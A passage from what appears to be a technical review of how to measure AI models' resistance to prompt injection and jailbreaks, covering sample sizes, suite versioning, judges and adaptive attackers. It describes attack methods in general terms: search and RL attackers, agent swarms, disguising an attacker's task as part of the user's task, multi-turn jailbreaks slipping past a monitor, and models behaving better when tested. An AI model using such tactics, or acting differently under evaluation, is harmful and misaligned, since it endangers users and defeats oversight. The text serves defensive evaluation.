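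A stricter definition of failure can help, though, because it makes failures more common. If the maker counts every unauthorised email, even one sent to a garbled address, it can learn more from the same 520 messages than if it counts only emails that deliver stolen data.

### Why 520 messages may count as far fewer

These figures assume independent trials, but testers rarely write 520 unrelated messages. They might write 20 templates and make 26 variants of each by changing names and wording. An assistant that ignores one variant will probably ignore the next, so the later variants add little evidence.

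Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 if they are as independent as results from unrelated messages to 1 if they always agree. With 26 variants and a ρ of 0.1, a value Kaur uses for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5. Dividing 520 by 3.5 gives an effective sample of about 149, and the rule of three then puts the upper bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. This is only a rough guide, and for a published figure Kaur recommends a statistical model that accounts for the correlation directly.

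The true correlation may be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The measured correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models. At a correlation of 0.9, the 520 messages would be equivalent to about 22 independent ones, hardly more than one per template.

Security tests have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped similar prompts in attack sets from the security scanner Garak and found that treating the prompts as independent could overstate the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In one set, the plain averages for two small models were 31% and 21%. After the correction they were 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference between the models came from the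 mix of prompts in the set.

The maker can't estimate the correlation between outcomes from a clean run, because every outcome is the same. It could get an estimate by sending the same messages to its positive control, where some of them should work.

Sampling several responses to each prompt creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. From this, Kaur calculates a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

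Some of the 520 messages may not count as trials. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that a delivery failure or a timeout does not show that an agent resisted an attack. If 100 messages timed out, the maker has 420 trials and an upper bound of 0.71%. *MetaPI* (2026) therefore gives two attack success rates, one for a fixed set of attacks and one that excludes attacks that, according to the records, never reached the agent.

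Leaving out every doubtful case can also mislead. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), most harnesses record an attempt they cannot score as a failed attack. Such attempts include responses that the model's provider blocked or that broke off early, and the paper argues that the attack was working in a disproportionate share of them. The maker should therefore report the number of unscored attempts separately.

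### A campaign is one trial

When the attacker adapts, Kaur counts a specialist's whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it includes. If one of the maker's two specialists misunderstands the filter on her first day, all 260 of her messages may share the mistake. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting messages instead of campaigns.

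One campaign can still be strong evidence. Kaur replaces p1 with q1, the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system, and p0 with q0, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. Matching that with a fixed set would take about 4,400 prompts against a system that fails 0.1% of the time. But if q1 stays at 0.9 and the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, perhaps because the judge counts harmless replies as successes, it takes five failed campaigns in a row to reach a ratio of 0.13. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

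The maker needs a positive control to measure q1. It could ask the specialists to attack a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off, without telling them which copy they have. Their failure against the real product is informative if they break the control in nine campaigns out of ten, but it is no evidence of safety if they never break the control.

### What Kaur asks developers to report

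Kaur's template has 22 fields, which a developer fills in once for each model and each category of harm. The table shows the main fields, filled in for the version of the mail assistant's test that used 20 templates.

| Field | Entry for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Unauthorised sending of mail, caused by a stranger who can only email the user |
| Procedure and trial unit | Fixed attack set; each message is one trial |
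| Trials, failures, responses per message | 520, 0, 1 |
| Correlation and effective sample | 0.1, from the positive control; about 149 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 0.57% if the messages are independent; a second, higher figure that allows for the templates |
| Threshold for the likelihood ratio | 0.01, from a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds |
| Failure rates compared | 1% for an unsafe system, checked on the positive control; 0.5% for an acceptable one |
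| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.07 if independent; roughly 0.5 with the smaller effective sample |
| Claim supported | The test halves the odds that the assistant is unsafe |
| Coverage | How closely the messages resemble those in real use; results on types of attack held back from development |

The completed template supports a much weaker claim than "no successful injection in 520 attempts", mostly because the attempts used message templates. The maker would have to write more messages, and more varied ones, to reach its threshold.

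Developers seldom publish this much. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none reported with the correlation between trials. Most of the missing figures would be easy to report because the developer already has the data. The exceptions are the success rates on control systems, which may require new experiments.

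### When two success rates can be compared

A buyer may care less about the assistant's own failure rate than about whether a rival product's is lower. Comparing two systems takes more data than measuring one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates would be unsound however much data the testers had. It treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the definition of success and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries. Two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example,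 if one drug's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, that doesn't show the first drug is better. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own probability accurately.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which had success rates of 89% and 31% against the same model. The researchers sampled 392 responses per request for the first method, counting a success if the best one qualified, but only one response per request for the second. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the figures do not show which method is better.

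The choice of budget can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when both were limited to five responses per request. The change also altered how one of the attacks searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving each method the same number of responses.

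Bad prompts can make a test invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found some that no reasonable reader would forbid, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, only one clearly broke the policy the set was meant to test. A model that answers the other nine gets a worse score without doing anything clearly wrong. Prompts may also be harder in some categories than in others, so a higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the questions about adult content were easier to answer.

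The judge's errors can also distort a comparison. In an example from the same paper, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

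### The average message and the worst one

Kaur's calculation for fixed prompts is seriously limited as a guide to security because it concerns an average over the messages the testers sampled. Suppose 999 of every thousand messages a tester might write never work and one always does. The average failure rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 520 messages will include no working message 59% of the time, but a thief who finds one can use it on every customer.

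Kaur acknowledges that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate for messages drawn differently from the test messages, unless the tester can show how the two sets are related. Prompts in two popular attack sets were over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. This does not prove that the prompts differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

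More elaborate statistics do not remove the problem. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a guarantee on the share of attacks that a screening model misses. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of attacks changes, and it doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate the worst case from a sample. They first estimate how likely each prompt is to draw out a forbidden answer, even if it has not yet done so. They then fit a line through the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale and extend it to a larger number of prompts. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted how likely the most dangerous of up to 90,000 prompts was to draw out a forbidden answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of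 the time. Such a forecast would be more useful to the mail assistant's maker than an average, but it assumes that future attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the testers, which is not true of a thief who studies the filter.

Other methods can measure rare failures with fewer trials. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make it give harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which Kaur's table lists a minimum of 13,862 trials. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on small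 models by altering the models' weights. Kaur's sample sizes are therefore minimums only for ordinary sampling.

These methods need access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents its model from another may not have. They also estimate the risk for one fixed input at a time. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one message is weak evidence that its paraphrases are also low-risk.

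Kaur's extension to campaigns deals with part of the problem, because the trial now includes the search for the worst message. The maker measures how often a given kind of attacker finds a message that works, rather than how often a typical message works. This matches the claim that a stated attacker fails within a stated budget. The result still gives no evidence about a better attacker, whose q1 and q0 would be different.

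Both rates are hard to estimate. An assistant with its filter switched off is probably easier to break than one with a subtle flaw, so q1 measured on the first may be too high for the second. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also make q1 misleading. Kaur considers q0 harder still, because estimating it requires a system that the testers already know to be acceptable, and they are trying to establish exactly that about the product. Kaur's fallback is an upper limit for q0, which errs on the side of caution by understating the evidence.

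Having too few campaigns is another obstacle. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested ways of spotting models that hide their abilities. They judged that ten models of known status were too few to estimate detection rates.

The mail assistant's maker would face the same shortage. Suppose its specialists broke an unsafe control in all five campaigns and an acceptable one in none of five. At 95% confidence, q1 could still be as low as 0.55 and q0 as high as 0.45, which would give a failed campaign against the product a likelihood ratio of 0.82. That is even weaker evidence than the clean result on 520 messages, which had a ratio of 0.77 at the lower pair of rates. Twenty campaigns on each control, with the same perfect separation, would lower the ratio to 0.16. At 20 hours per campaign, they would take 800 hours of specialist work before anyone attacks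 the product. An automated attacker can repeat a campaign with far less human work, but every run may miss the same weaknesses.

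## Fixed test suites and how they are versioned

A fixed test suite takes far less effort than 800 hours of specialist work. The maker of the mail assistant writes the attacks once, and a program can run them again after every change to the product. Comparing the results of two runs is useful only if nothing except the product has changed between them.

### How AgentDojo works

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) calls AgentDojo the most popular fixed test suite for prompt injection. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released AgentDojo in 2024. It simulates an office, a team chat, a travel service and a bank, each with tools for the agent and invented data. Each also lists user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injected goals, such as sending money to the attacker.

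AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injected goal in the same setting. The first release had 97 tasks and 27 goals, which made 629 pairs. For each pair, the harness puts the attack where the agent will come across it during the task, for example inside a bill, and then runs the agent. Short programs then check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

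The suite reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without doing anything for the attacker, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. Readers need the first two figures because an agent that can't do anything can't carry out an attacker's goal either. This mattered in 2024, when the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even with no attack.

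AgentDojo's suites have version numbers, and a result means little without one. A later version raised the number of injected goals in the workspace suite from 6 to 14. This brought the total to 949 pairs of user task and injected goal, and raised the workspace suite's share of them from 38% in the first release to 59%. An agent that behaved exactly as before on every old pair could therefore get a different overall score.

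The early scores are now out of date. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, and by that autumn those models had saturated the static suites, with scores too close to perfect to tell them apart. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is now expected of a frontier model, and it is weak evidence of security because Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had scored well against fixed ones.

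### What has to stay the same

To repeat the test of 520 messages, someone would need at least the following information.

| What to record | Entry for the mail assistant | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact dated version | A provider can replace the model and keep its name |
| System prompt | Full text and version number | One new sentence can change how the model treats incoming mail |
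| Tools and permissions | Read, search and send, without confirmation | An assistant that has to ask first may leak less |
| Safeguards | Filter version and threshold | A stricter threshold blocks more attacks and more ordinary mail |
| Attack set | 20 templates with 26 variants each, version 1.0 | Different wording is a different attack |
| Judge | Version of the program that reads the outbox, and its rule | A new rule can change the score on its own |
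| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; maximum length of reply | A higher temperature makes rare answers more likely |
| Number of runs | One per message | More tries give an attack more chances |
| Harness | Software version and contents of the test mailbox | The planted message may sit too far down the inbox |

Even when all nine are fixed, individual verdicts can change between runs. The maker should compare rates over several runs and repeat any attack that newly succeeds before blaming the latest update. If the maker rents the model, the provider may also withdraw the old snapshot, and then nobody can repeat the test. Complete recordings of the original runs would at least let an outsider judge those runs again.

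### Linking each test to the threat model

Suppose the maker's threat model has two lines. The first is that a stranger must not be able to use the text of a message to make the assistant send mail, and the second is the same for attachments. Templates 1 to 12 test the first line and templates 13 to 20 test the second, so 312 of the 520 messages are evidence for the first and 208 for the second.

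If the maker now connects the assistant to a team chat, the threat model gets a third line with no tests next to it, and anyone who reads the list can see the gap. The old results also go out of date, because the assistant may behave differently with the new tool.

The threat model can change while the product stays the same. For example, if the maker learns that criminals have obtained a copy of the filter, it may amend the first line to say that the stranger knows how the filter works. It wrote templates 1 to 12 for a stranger who didn't know this, so their results don't support the amended line. Changing a test affects fewer results. If the maker rewrites template 7, it has to rerun that template's 26 messages, but the other 494 results stand.

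This works only if the labels keep their meaning. OWASP publishes each release of its AI security standard in a numbered folder, locks the folder and does all further work in a new one. A full reference starts with the version, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because a reference without a version points to the latest text, which may have changed. The maker could label a test "v1.0-M07" and record that it belongs to line 1 of threat model 1.0.

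The maker should give an attack set a new version number after any edit, rather than making small fixes without one as OWASP does. Even seemingly harmless rewording can change how well an attack works, whereas correcting a typo in a checklist makes no difference.

### A plan published before the test

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing AI firewalls, products that inspect what goes into and comes out of a model. The testing company published it in March 2026, before the tests began, and registered it with AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. The plan lists 18 candidate products and 32 scenarios. Eight scenarios concern input to the model, 13 its output, and three the documents the application retrieves. In the other eight, the firewall has to let through harmless requests that look like attacks, such as staff training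 about prompt injection.

A firewall gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without logging, 25% for one that it only logs, and 0% for one that it neither blocks nor logs. The average can hide large differences between products, so a buyer would want the separate counts. One product could score 75% by blocking every attack without logging any, and another by blocking and logging three quarters of the attacks and missing the rest.

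Because the scoring rule is public, neither the laboratory nor a vendor can quietly change it after seeing the results. Vendors have two weeks to dispute a result, and SecureIQLab applies any correction to all vendors. A vendor that gets permission to withdraw after the tests appears in the report as "Tested, not published". But the plan calls for "multiple iterations" of each test without giving a number, states no budget for the human testers, and omits the details of the scenarios, which must be requested from the company. Keeping the attacks private makes it harder for vendors to prepare for them, but also prevents anyone from repeating the test from the plan alone.

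The plan also shows how labels without versions become ambiguous. It links its tests to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language models. Some of its labels include the year, but "LLM03: Training Data Poisoning" does not, and it comes from an older edition. In the 2025 list, LLM03 refers to supply chain risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. A reader who looks up "LLM03" today will therefore find a different risk from the one the label originally named.

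AMTSO's entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date but lists no results. SecureIQLab has published results from a separate test of 12 cloud products that protect web applications. On prompt injection, the lowest score was 35% and nine products scored 100%, so the test identified weak products but could not rank the top nine.

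### Public attacks that refute a claim

Even old attacks can show that a defence doesn't work. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences that screen or rewrite user prompts, or monitor the conversation. They ran 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from over 40 public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open-weight models without adapting the prompts to the defences. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and what the data should look like if the attacks violated it. The study produced 13,800 records.

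The clearest result is that a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds. Some automated attacks add a string of gibberish to the prompt, which the filter can block because its perplexity is high. The attacks in this set were fluent, with role-play and invented scenarios, so Pratap and colleagues predicted almost no detections. The result is enough to refute a claim that the filter stops jailbreaks in general, though its developers never made that claim and had warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

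Another defence is a monitor that checks a conversation after each turn and raises an alarm if it is becoming harmful. In this test, the attacks spread a forbidden request over four polite turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those (12%). It also raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, but they appear to be failed attacks, which an operator might well want to know about. The monitor's designers had not specified how to combine suspicion across turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose a rule, and their result applies to that version of the monitor.

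The study's claim that defences made some models easier to break is less convincing. Without a defence, four models refused all 100 single prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. With SmoothLLM, which scrambles a few characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers, Phi-4 complied with 38. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the study tested 30 combinations of model and defence, so one or two such differences would be unsurprising.

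Another reason for doubt is that the success rate against Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter in place. The filter only blocks prompts or lets them through, so it can't make a model answer something it would have refused. The rise must have come from random variation, mistakes by the judge or some other difference between the runs. The undefended test had only one answer per prompt, so nobody can tell how much of the change on Phi-4 has the same cause. The largest changes are more reliable, and one of them was an improvement. A defence that masks words and has the model fill them in cut the success rate against Granite from 56% to 28%.

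A model that passes a fixed test set can still be vulnerable to attack. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts, but by the rule of three, prompts of the same kind could still succeed up to 3% of the time. Four-turn attacks succeeded 75.7% of the time, even with the monitor running.

### How a pipeline can produce a false finding

A suite can also produce a score that has nothing to do with the model. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that edit a benchmark's questions to check whether it measures what it should. Changing a question's format should not affect the score, but reversing its meaning usually should. They audited five safety benchmarks on two small open-weight models, using 200 questions from each benchmark, and recorded their own bugs. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusal rather than attacks, but a security suite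 could have all five problems the researchers found.

| Problem | What happened in the audit | How it could happen to the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The edit never arrives | On two benchmarks, the scoring program ignored every change to the style of the answer labels | The maker rewrites a template, but the harness loads the old copy |
| The program can't read the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The program looks for "message sent" and misses other confirmations |
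| The scoring breaks the benchmark's rules | A score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | The program reads "blocked" as a success for the attacker |
| The error estimate separates matched results | The program resampled original and edited questions independently, which made the error range unreliable | The maker compares two filters on the same 520 messages as if the messages were unrelated |
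| The number has two meanings | One model's answers didn't change with a person's demographic group, which could mean a fair model or a useless test | The assistant sends no mail, because it resisted or because the sending tool was broken |

The first problem was easy to miss because the researchers had repaired one program while the scoring used another. A check on the repaired program found that only 0.2% of the edits on one benchmark and 1.8% on the other had no effect. In fact, none of the edits on either benchmark had any effect.

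While fixing that bug, they introduced another. The new scoring program looked for two words among the 50 to which the model assigned the highest probability. It usually found neither and defaulted to the more common answer, so changes of format and wording seemed to have no effect. The researchers noticed the bug only when they looked at the raw probabilities. They now recommend inspecting the raw output with every repair and adding a test that fails on the old code.

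Li and colleagues also propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it, including that the edits reach the scoring program and that the model beats simple guessing. Of their ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were unsuitable for the measure, three relied on a scoring method that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. None could be confirmed because the researchers had not finished implementing the checks. The study shows that such errors occur but does not measure how often. The researchers' most useful request is that auditors publish a log of their bugs, with the effect of each on the headline number.

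### Checking the judge

The safest judge is a program that checks a plain fact, such as whether an email was sent and to which address, but someone still has to choose the rule. Kurakin and colleagues built a suite whose program compares the details of the agent's action with those the attacker wanted. For text, it compares which characters appear and how often, but ignores their order. An email sent to an address with two letters swapped would therefore count as a complete success for the attacker. That suits the mail assistant's rule against any unauthorised email, but it would be wrong in a test that counts only stolen data.

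Scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether the reply gives real help, and testers usually use a model as the judge. Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a small model trained to recognise unsafe content, and had three people check a subset of its verdicts. Such a judge can mistake a dramatic but empty reply for a success, or miss useful instructions inside a story. It also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so an attack may fool both the tested model and the judge.

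Checking a random sample of verdicts is a weak test when successes are rare. Suppose a model judges the 520 runs and finds no successful injection, and a person then checks 100 of them and agrees each time. At 95% confidence, the model could have missed as many as 13 successful injections among the 520 runs. That is 2.5% of the runs, far above the 0.57% that the maker hopes to claim.

The maker would learn more by testing the judge on recordings of known leaks from the positive control. If it detects 60 out of 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of such leaks, and allowing for that raises the upper bound only from 0.57% to 0.60%. The recordings need to include unusual cases, such as a garbled address or data hidden in a calendar invitation, because a judge that detects every ordinary leak can still miss these. A person should also check every success the judge reports, which takes little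 time if there are few.

When the maker replaces the judge, it should run the new judge on the old recordings. Otherwise, if the new judge is stricter, the maker may wrongly conclude that the assistant has become weaker.

### What remains after developers train on a suite

Fixed suites are best at finding regressions, which are failures that an update has introduced or brought back. If an attack message that never worked in March works repeatedly in April, and only the filter has changed, the new filter is almost certainly the cause. An adaptive attacker is less suited to finding regressions because its attacks differ between runs.

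A fixed list of known techniques can also set a minimum standard. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) started with more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and tried 1,500 combinations of them on each of four leading models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying standard, which also has a version number, treats a failure as proof that public techniques can break a model, but does not treat a pass as proof of security.

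A pass on a public suite proves less as the suite gets older. Developers can train a model on the published attacks, or the attacks can end up in its training data by accident. The model may then recognise their wording without having learned to ignore planted instructions in general. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether the model has learned to do this or only recognises the published attacks.

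Most of the older suites use harmful goals, such as stealing data, so a model may also pass because it recognises the harm rather than because it resists injection. Kurakin and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios with mostly harmless goals unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the planted instruction is to record some health measurements. Models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks followed planted instructions when a capable automated attacker wrote them.

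The maker of the mail assistant could keep a second set of attacks private and never train on it. If the two sets were equally hard at first, and a later version of the assistant resists every public attack but fails against 4% of the private ones, that version has probably learned the public set. The private set also becomes less useful over time, because the maker will fix each failure it finds. The maker can then move those attacks to the regression suite and write new ones for the next version of the private set.

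## Automated attackers that adapt to the defence

Writing new attacks by hand is tedious, so the mail assistant's maker can use a program to write them. The program can use the assistant's replies to improve its next attempt. Nasr and colleagues describe such attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some messages, scores how close each came to working, selects the best and updates its approach before proposing more, while a fixed test suite goes through the loop only once.

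### Twelve defences that had looked almost perfect

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used this loop to test twelve published defences with four families of attack. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would make the attacker's desired answer more likely. In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the messages, and training adjusts it after each round to favour those that scored well. A search attack keeps a pool of messages and has a language model rewrite the most promising ones. In the fourth family, people write the attacks by trial and error.

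The choice of attack depends partly on access to the model. Gradient attacks need the model's internal numbers (white-box access), while the other three families can work from output probabilities or the finished text alone (black-box access). White-box access is a limited advantage. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable on language models because a small change of wording can alter the output unpredictably. They recommend the other methods.

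For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to break it.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
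| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
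| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of these defences had blocked almost every attack in their developers' own tests. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The search attack raised all three rates above 95%. One common trick was to present the attacker's task as a step the user's task required, so reminding the model of the user's request did nothing to stop it.

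The defences that relied on training failed because training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model from new ones, as was already known from image recognition. The training that helped in image recognition used a program to keep generating new attacks while the model learned.

The table's results can't be used to rank the defences, because the defences faced different tests. StruQ failed if the model printed a set phrase, while MetaSecAlign failed only if an agent carried out the attacker's task. The search attack also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger writing to the mail assistant would never see. But hiding a defence's design may not help much, since the search attack beat MELON three times out of four without any information about how MELON worked.

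Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants succeeded in all of them despite having limited information about their targets. The comparison favours the participants, because they were credited with a case if any one of them solved it. Still, a developer who relied on the search attack alone would have missed nearly a third of the failures.

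Under the study's rule, when people and programs together do not break a defence, they only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating the study's attacks as a target. A defence tuned to beat one attack program has much the same weakness as one tuned to a fixed list of attacks.

### Sixteen agents against one model

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that the attacks had become too weak to find the remaining failures. In November 2026 they reported a test with a much stronger attacker, made up of 16 AI agents working in pairs.

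The swarm attacked 100 scenarios, mostly with harmless goals. In each one, the defending model worked on a user's task until its last tool call, and the attacker wrote part of what that tool returned. The attack was judged only on the model's next turn, and one working message was enough to break a scenario. Each agent could try 20 messages per scenario, which limited the swarm to 320 queries. The agents shared notes on a whiteboard, read leaderboards of the best messages so far and started from a library of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model.

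The researchers switched off Google's safety classifiers and its other defences outside the model. Their results therefore describe the Gemini models alone and probably overstate how easily an attacker could break Google's products. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each defender resisted. Attackers could not see the defender's reasoning.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 |
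|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If Google had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the three Flash models as attackers, it could have reported no successful attacks in 100 scenarios and, by the rule of three, an upper bound of about 3% on the attack success rate. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios with the same limit of 150 queries, and 34 by the end of the full budget. The 3% bound would have been correct for the Flash models but far too low for Gemini 4 Argon as an attacker.

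Gemini 4 Argon was the best attacker both against a copy of itself, where it might have had an advantage, and against the other six defenders. Kurakin and colleagues read its attempts and found that it checked the leaderboards more often than weaker attackers and that its attempts converged sooner on promising strategies. It was also better at making the attacker's request look necessary for the user's task.

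The perfect scores against weaker attackers are slightly less certain because, in a further comparison, Kurakin and colleagues report 99.1% instead of 100% for Gemini 4 Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, each broke about 3% of the scenarios.

Resistance also fell when the attacker could read the defender's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, resistance within 150 queries fell from 100% to 92% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 73% to 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash itself. If the mail assistant shows its reasoning to customers, a thief who buys a copy can read it too, so the maker should let its testers read it.

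The harmless goals make the results harder to apply to theft, because a model that obeys an instruction to log someone's blood pressure might still refuse to send a bank statement to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues answer that an attacker can build a harmful action out of harmless-looking steps. The goals suit the mail assistant in any case, because its rule forbids every unauthorised email, including harmless ones.

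Some of the same models appear much more secure when the attack is fixed. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, also from November 2026, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in at most 0.2% of episodes on two suites that used one unchanging attack. Against the Gemini 4 Argon swarm, none of the three resisted in more than 5% of scenarios. The goals and software also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to adaptation. The Beam report states that its figures measure resistance to that one attack, not to attackers who adapt.

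### How success grows with the number of attempts

Kurakin and colleagues' results at 150 and 320 queries are two points on a curve, and a reader needs several points to judge a defence. The best-known curve is for Claude Opus 4.5, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic's system card, the safety document it published with the model, shows that these figures come from a test using attacks that Gray Swan had collected from a contest among human experts and selected because they worked on several models. Narisetty and colleagues instead attribute the figures to an adaptive attack program in coding tasks.

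If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^n

That gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially for a hundred attempts. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others, so early attempts break the easy ones and later attempts mostly fail on the rest. If an attack worked 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the others, the success rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured.

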